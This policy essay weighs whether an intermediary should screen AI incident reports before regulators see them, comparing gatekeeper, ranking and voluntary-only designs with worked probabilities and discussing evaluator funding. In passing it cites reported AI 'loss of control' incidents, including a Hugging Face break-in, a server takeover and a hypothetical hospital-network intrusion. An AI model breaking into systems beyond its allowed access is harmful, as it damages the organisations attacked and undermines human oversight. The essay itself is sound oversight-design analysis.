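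## Can an intermediary screen reports without weakening oversight?

An intermediary can screen reports without weakening oversight if it sets the order in which officials read them but cannot withhold any. If it can withhold reports, oversight depends on its judgement, which the regulator cannot easily check. Regulators lack people who understand the reports, which is still a good reason to give an intermediary some role.

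### The case for screening

Few people can tell whether a result like the server takeover is alarming or routine, and many of them work for AI companies. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security + Technology, Khan (2026) expects that a credible government evaluator would have to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, and could not easily match what those developers pay. California, New York, Illinois and the EU would all compete for the same people. A single expert team could sort reports for all four, and each regulator could use its own staff to respond to the serious ones.

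Regulators may also receive too many trivial reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the law defines dangerous capabilities vaguely, companies will report too much for fear of liability if they stay silent. They point to problems at the CyberTipline, the American hotline to which online platforms must report child sexual abuse material. A private non-profit runs the hotline and passes reports to the police, who have struggled to tell which ones to investigate first. So an intermediary does not by itself solve the problem of too many poor reports.

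AI reports could be numerous too. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute that count, but if five developers each had 80 such incidents to report, officials would receive 400 reports.

An intermediary could also reduce the number of people who see hazardous details. If it kept the only full copy and sent 20 offices a summary, the yearly chance of a leak of the full report would fall from 33% to 2%, assuming, as earlier, a 2% risk at each office.

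Finally, people may speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them, as pilots do with NASA. O'Brien and colleagues add that outside researchers without a trusted place to report may publish a finding too early, which can alert attackers. O'Brien and colleagues also found no clear way for a developer and its contracted evaluator to settle disagreements about how serious a finding is. An expert intermediary could give a third opinion.

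### The case against

Screening takes time. Recommendations that Newsom released in November would cut California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. NASA's analysts have five working days to read a new report. If an intermediary for AI reports took that long, officials might hear of an incident nine days after its discovery, even if the developer met the 48-hour deadline. The delay would probably be longest in an emergency, when several developers might report at once.

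An intermediary may also favour the companies it depends on. It could do this without hiding anything, by rating a borderline report "moderate" instead of "serious", and an outsider would find it hard to prove the rating wrong.

Adding an intermediary also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a serious report never reaches the regulator, the developer could truthfully say that it reported on time, the intermediary that it followed its criteria, and the regulator that it never saw the report.

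The most serious objection is that the regulator would not know what the intermediary had screened out. It could not tell whether the screening criteria were too strict, and it could miss a pattern across several reports that the intermediary had reasonably set aside as minor. Officials who read only a selection of reports would also get less practice at recognising a grave one.

### Three designs

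These objections apply with different force depending on how much power the intermediary has.

| Design | What the intermediary decides | What the regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Which reports to forward | Only the reports it forwards |
| Ranking | The order in which officials should read the reports | Every report |
| Voluntary-only | What to do with voluntary reports | Every compulsory report, and any voluntary ones the intermediary passes on |

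The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed is closest to a gatekeeper because it would pass "noteworthy" reports to the agencies that respond, although developers could also bypass it. NASA's programme is close to the voluntary-only design because aircraft operators must still report accidents directly to investigators.

### What happens to 400 reports

Suppose developers file 400 reports in a year, of which 20 are grave. An intermediary forwards 60, including 18 of the grave ones. Officials benefit a great deal, because 30% of the reports they read are now grave, instead of 5%. But the 340 reports the intermediary sets aside include two grave ones.

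The regulator could check the gatekeeper's work by reading *n* of those 340 reports, chosen at random. Its chance of seeing at least one of the two would be:

P(at least one) = 1 − (340 − n)/340 × (339 − n)/339

| Share of the 340 that officials read | Total they read, with the 60 forwarded | Chance of seeing at least one of the two | Chance of seeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (34 reports) | 94 | 19% | 1% |
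| 50% (170) | 230 | 75% | 25% |
| 69% (233) | 293 | 90% | 47% |
| 100% (340) | 400 | 100% | 100% |

Random checks are a poor way to recover lost reports because grave ones are so rare. Officials would have to read almost three-quarters of all reports to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the two grave reports, and that would remove most of the benefit of screening.

Random checks are better at exposing a bad gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper had set aside ten grave reports instead of two, a 10% sample would have about a 66% chance of including at least one. A gatekeeper that missed two every year would have about a 65% chance of being caught within five years at that sampling rate. By then, however, some of the missed dangers might already have caused harm.

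Now suppose the intermediary ranks all 400 reports and the regulator can read any of them. Officials read the top 60 as before, but replace the 10% random sample of 34 reports with the 34 ranked 61st to 94th. If the intermediary only slightly underrated the two grave reports, so that each is equally likely to be anywhere from 61st to 160th, the chance of reading at least one rises from 19% to about 57%.

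Having an intermediary rank reports for officials works only if the ranking is informative. If the intermediary misunderstood a report and ranked it 390th, officials working down the list would not reach it, but a random sample might include it. Besides the top-ranked reports, officials should therefore read some of those ranked just below them and some chosen at random.

Full access also lets officials return to reports they did not read at first. If a model breaks into a hospital's network in June, they can search all 400 reports for similar methods. Under the gatekeeper design, they would have to ask the intermediary to search, and it might be reluctant to find evidence of its own mistake.

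With this number of reports, officials might be able to read all of them. If a specialist needed two working days for each report, 400 reports would take 800 working days, which is less than a year's work for four full-time analysts. The regulator could read the highest-ranked reports immediately and the rest within three months. A ranking mistake would then delay a report by at most a few months, which could still be dangerous but is better than the regulator never seeing it.

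The number of grave reports missed under the voluntary-only design depends on which reports the law makes compulsory. Suppose 100 of the 400 reports are compulsory, including 16 of the 20 grave ones. The regulator reads those 100 itself, and the intermediary screens the other 300, which include four grave reports. If the intermediary still recognised 90% of grave reports, it would miss 0.4 a year on average, compared with two under the gatekeeper design. But under a narrow trigger like California's, perhaps only four of the 20 grave reports would be compulsory. The intermediary would then screen the other 16 and miss 1.6 a year on average, almost as many as under the gatekeeper design.

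Missing a voluntary report may be a smaller loss than missing a mandatory one, since the regulator might never have received it without the intermediary. Limiting the intermediary to voluntary reports also suits models whose weights anyone can download. Khan points out that developers cannot observe incidents involving these models once they have released the weights. Victims and researchers are the most likely to notice such incidents, and they usually have no duty to report them.

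### Making screening safer

The law should leave the duty to report with the developer, even if it allows intermediaries. Otherwise, a developer could choose a slow or friendly intermediary and consider its duty done. The simplest solution is an electronic form that sends the report to the regulator and the intermediary at the same time. The regulator's receipt would show when the report arrived, so a mistake by the intermediary could not make the developer late.

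If lawmakers still want a gatekeeper, they can require it to forward certain reports immediately, such as any theft of a model's weights, any unauthorised access to another organisation's system, and any confirmed test result that exceeds an official limit. If these rules covered 15 of the 20 grave reports each year, the gatekeeper would use its own judgement on only five. If it forwarded 90% of those, it would miss one every two years on average.

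The list should name facts that people can check, because they can easily disagree about what words like "severe" mean. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyber incidents, the government had still not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. The gatekeeper should also have to forward any report that the developer and its evaluator disagree about.

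A time limit helps only if the law specifies what happens when the intermediary misses it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law that would give CAISI a deadline to finish evaluating a model and let the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI was late. Khan objects that this allows a release just when the regulator is overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. An intermediary should face the opposite rule. If it has not finished with a report within, say, 24 hours, the system should send the report to the regulator unsorted.

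The regulator can also test the intermediary with invented reports, much as airports test security staff with dummy weapons. Because grave reports are rare, officials would learn much more about the intermediary's accuracy from 20 planted ones than from a random sample of 34 rejected reports. But a test with only 20 reports is still imprecise. If the intermediary forwarded 18 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

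A second reader could prevent more mistakes than a random check. Suppose two people at the intermediary read every report independently, each as accurately as in the example, and the intermediary forwards anything that either of them considers grave. It would forward about 99 reports and miss 0.2 grave ones on average. With one reader and a 10% sample, officials would read almost as many reports, 94, but would miss 1.8 grave ones. In practice, the second reader would be less useful than these figures suggest, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so a reader from another organisation would help more.

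Employees and evaluators who think the intermediary has suppressed a report should also be able to go directly to the regulator, and developers' contracts should not stop them. The California recommendations would help by extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. OpenAI's federal proposal would also help by requiring outside assessors to give their findings to CAISI, so that officials could compare the developer's account of a model with the assessors'.

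### Who should pay the intermediary?

AI evaluators already face the conflict of interest that a screening body would face. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ran on credits that OpenAI paid for and used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. The findings embarrassed OpenAI, and the funding does not show that the company influenced them. But an evaluator that cannot afford such an investigation without the developer's help may be unable to do one that the developer opposes.

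According to iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, Anthropic suggested to Newsom on 15 October that evaluators be paid from a shared state-run fund rather than directly by the companies they assess. This would go further than the framework Anthropic published in June, under which the developer would hire its own evaluator. OpenAI's federal proposal would also have large developers hire their own auditors.

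Frontier developers are so few that losing one as a client could be very costly for an evaluator. An evaluator with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. If a state-run fund paid evaluators, an angry developer could not cut off its evaluator's pay. But if the developer could still choose its evaluator, the evaluator would have a reason to please it. The fund would also need to be large enough to pay for expensive investigations, or evaluators would continue to rely on developers' credits.

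For this reason, who chooses the evaluator matters as much as who pays. Khan recommends independent selection and rotation, so that no evaluator stays with the same company for too long. The California recommendations propose that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. They would also require auditors to hold a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or lacked expertise. They would put a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, so developers would apparently keep paying them. That could work if developers had no say in which auditors they paid.

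An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a central fund. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about an AI model.

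A state-run fund also makes evaluators dependent on the state. A governor who wanted to attract AI companies could cut the fund or appoint lenient managers. Fixing the funding for several years and requiring evaluators to publish their findings would make this harder. Evaluators would also need a legal right to see models and records. Saurous's remark was about keeping a working relationship, and a developer that no longer pays its evaluator can still make the evaluator's work difficult.

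### Do outside testers or governments have more capacity?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He was defending his American AI Security Act, which he and the Republican Mike Lawler had introduced a week earlier. The bill would require developers to let the NSA review powerful models before release.

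O'Brien and colleagues note that a model might work out classified information, such as nuclear secrets, and that someone who received it without authorisation could face criminal penalties, though it is unclear how the law would apply to AI. An intermediary without staff who hold security clearances could not safely handle a full report about such a model, or compare the finding with classified intelligence about what hostile groups are trying to do.

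But government evaluators have similar problems. OpenAI says that before CAISI takes on major new duties, it would need a permanent legal basis, enough funding, faster hiring, help from security agencies and access to classified computers. Khan adds that there are no usable arrangements yet for giving CAISI's staff clearances and sharing other agencies' data with them. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks this would be tight because of the cost of expert staff and classified computer systems, rather than of running tests. METR's $400,000 of tokens would be 0.4% of that budget.

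Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and let it take 30 more. If the NSA did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Outside testers may also have better access to models than officials do. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on what each needs, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can question the researchers who built them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. These organisations will understand OpenAI's models well, but they have this access only because OpenAI agreed to it.

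Gottheimer was talking about tests of whole models, which require much more work than ranking reports. To rank a report, a specialist has to understand the developer's test and judge how serious the result is, but does not have to repeat the test. Outside experts could rank most reports from a summary and leave the classified parts to officials with clearances.

The government could also rank reports itself. Khan argues that outside assessors make sense when officials have too much work to handle, but that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. She considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable if the number of models grows. The same reasoning applies to reports. CAISI could rank them for the offices with the power to act, and no developer would be paying it. Its staff might still hope to work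 for a developer later, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before they change jobs.

### Which design do the arguments support?

The shortage of experts and the number of reports are both reasons to have an intermediary rank reports. Specialists can help officials find the serious ones quickly without having the power to withhold the others. The danger of delay is another reason for ranking, provided that the regulator receives each report at the same time as the intermediary.

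The need to protect hazardous details is the best argument for withholding anything from the regulator, but it justifies withholding only those details, not the whole report. Officials could receive a summary of every report and have the right to read the full version at the intermediary's office. If the regulator kept a second full copy instead, the chance of a leak in the earlier example would rise from 2% to about 4%.

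The argument about candour supports the voluntary-only design. It is less convincing for compulsory reports, because restricting how those reports are used can encourage honesty without letting an intermediary hide them.

Combining ranking with screening of voluntary reports only therefore seems best. Compulsory reports would go to both the regulator and a technical body that ranks them, while a separate intermediary would screen voluntary reports and pass on any urgent dangers. The gatekeeper design has the least support because ranking can give the regulator most of the same benefits.

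This conclusion depends partly on the example's 90% success rate, which is an assumption because no AI intermediary was screening compulsory reports in early December 2026. At 70%, an intermediary would miss an average of six grave reports a year. At 99%, it would miss an average of one every five years, which some governments might accept in return for tighter secrecy.

The number of reports is also uncertain. If developers' monitoring systems began to file near-miss reports automatically, the total might rise from 400 to 40,000. At two working days per report, the regulator would need more than 360 analysts to read them all, so most would go unread under any design. The regulator should still be able to search the unread reports, because one that looked trivial when it arrived could help explain a later attack.
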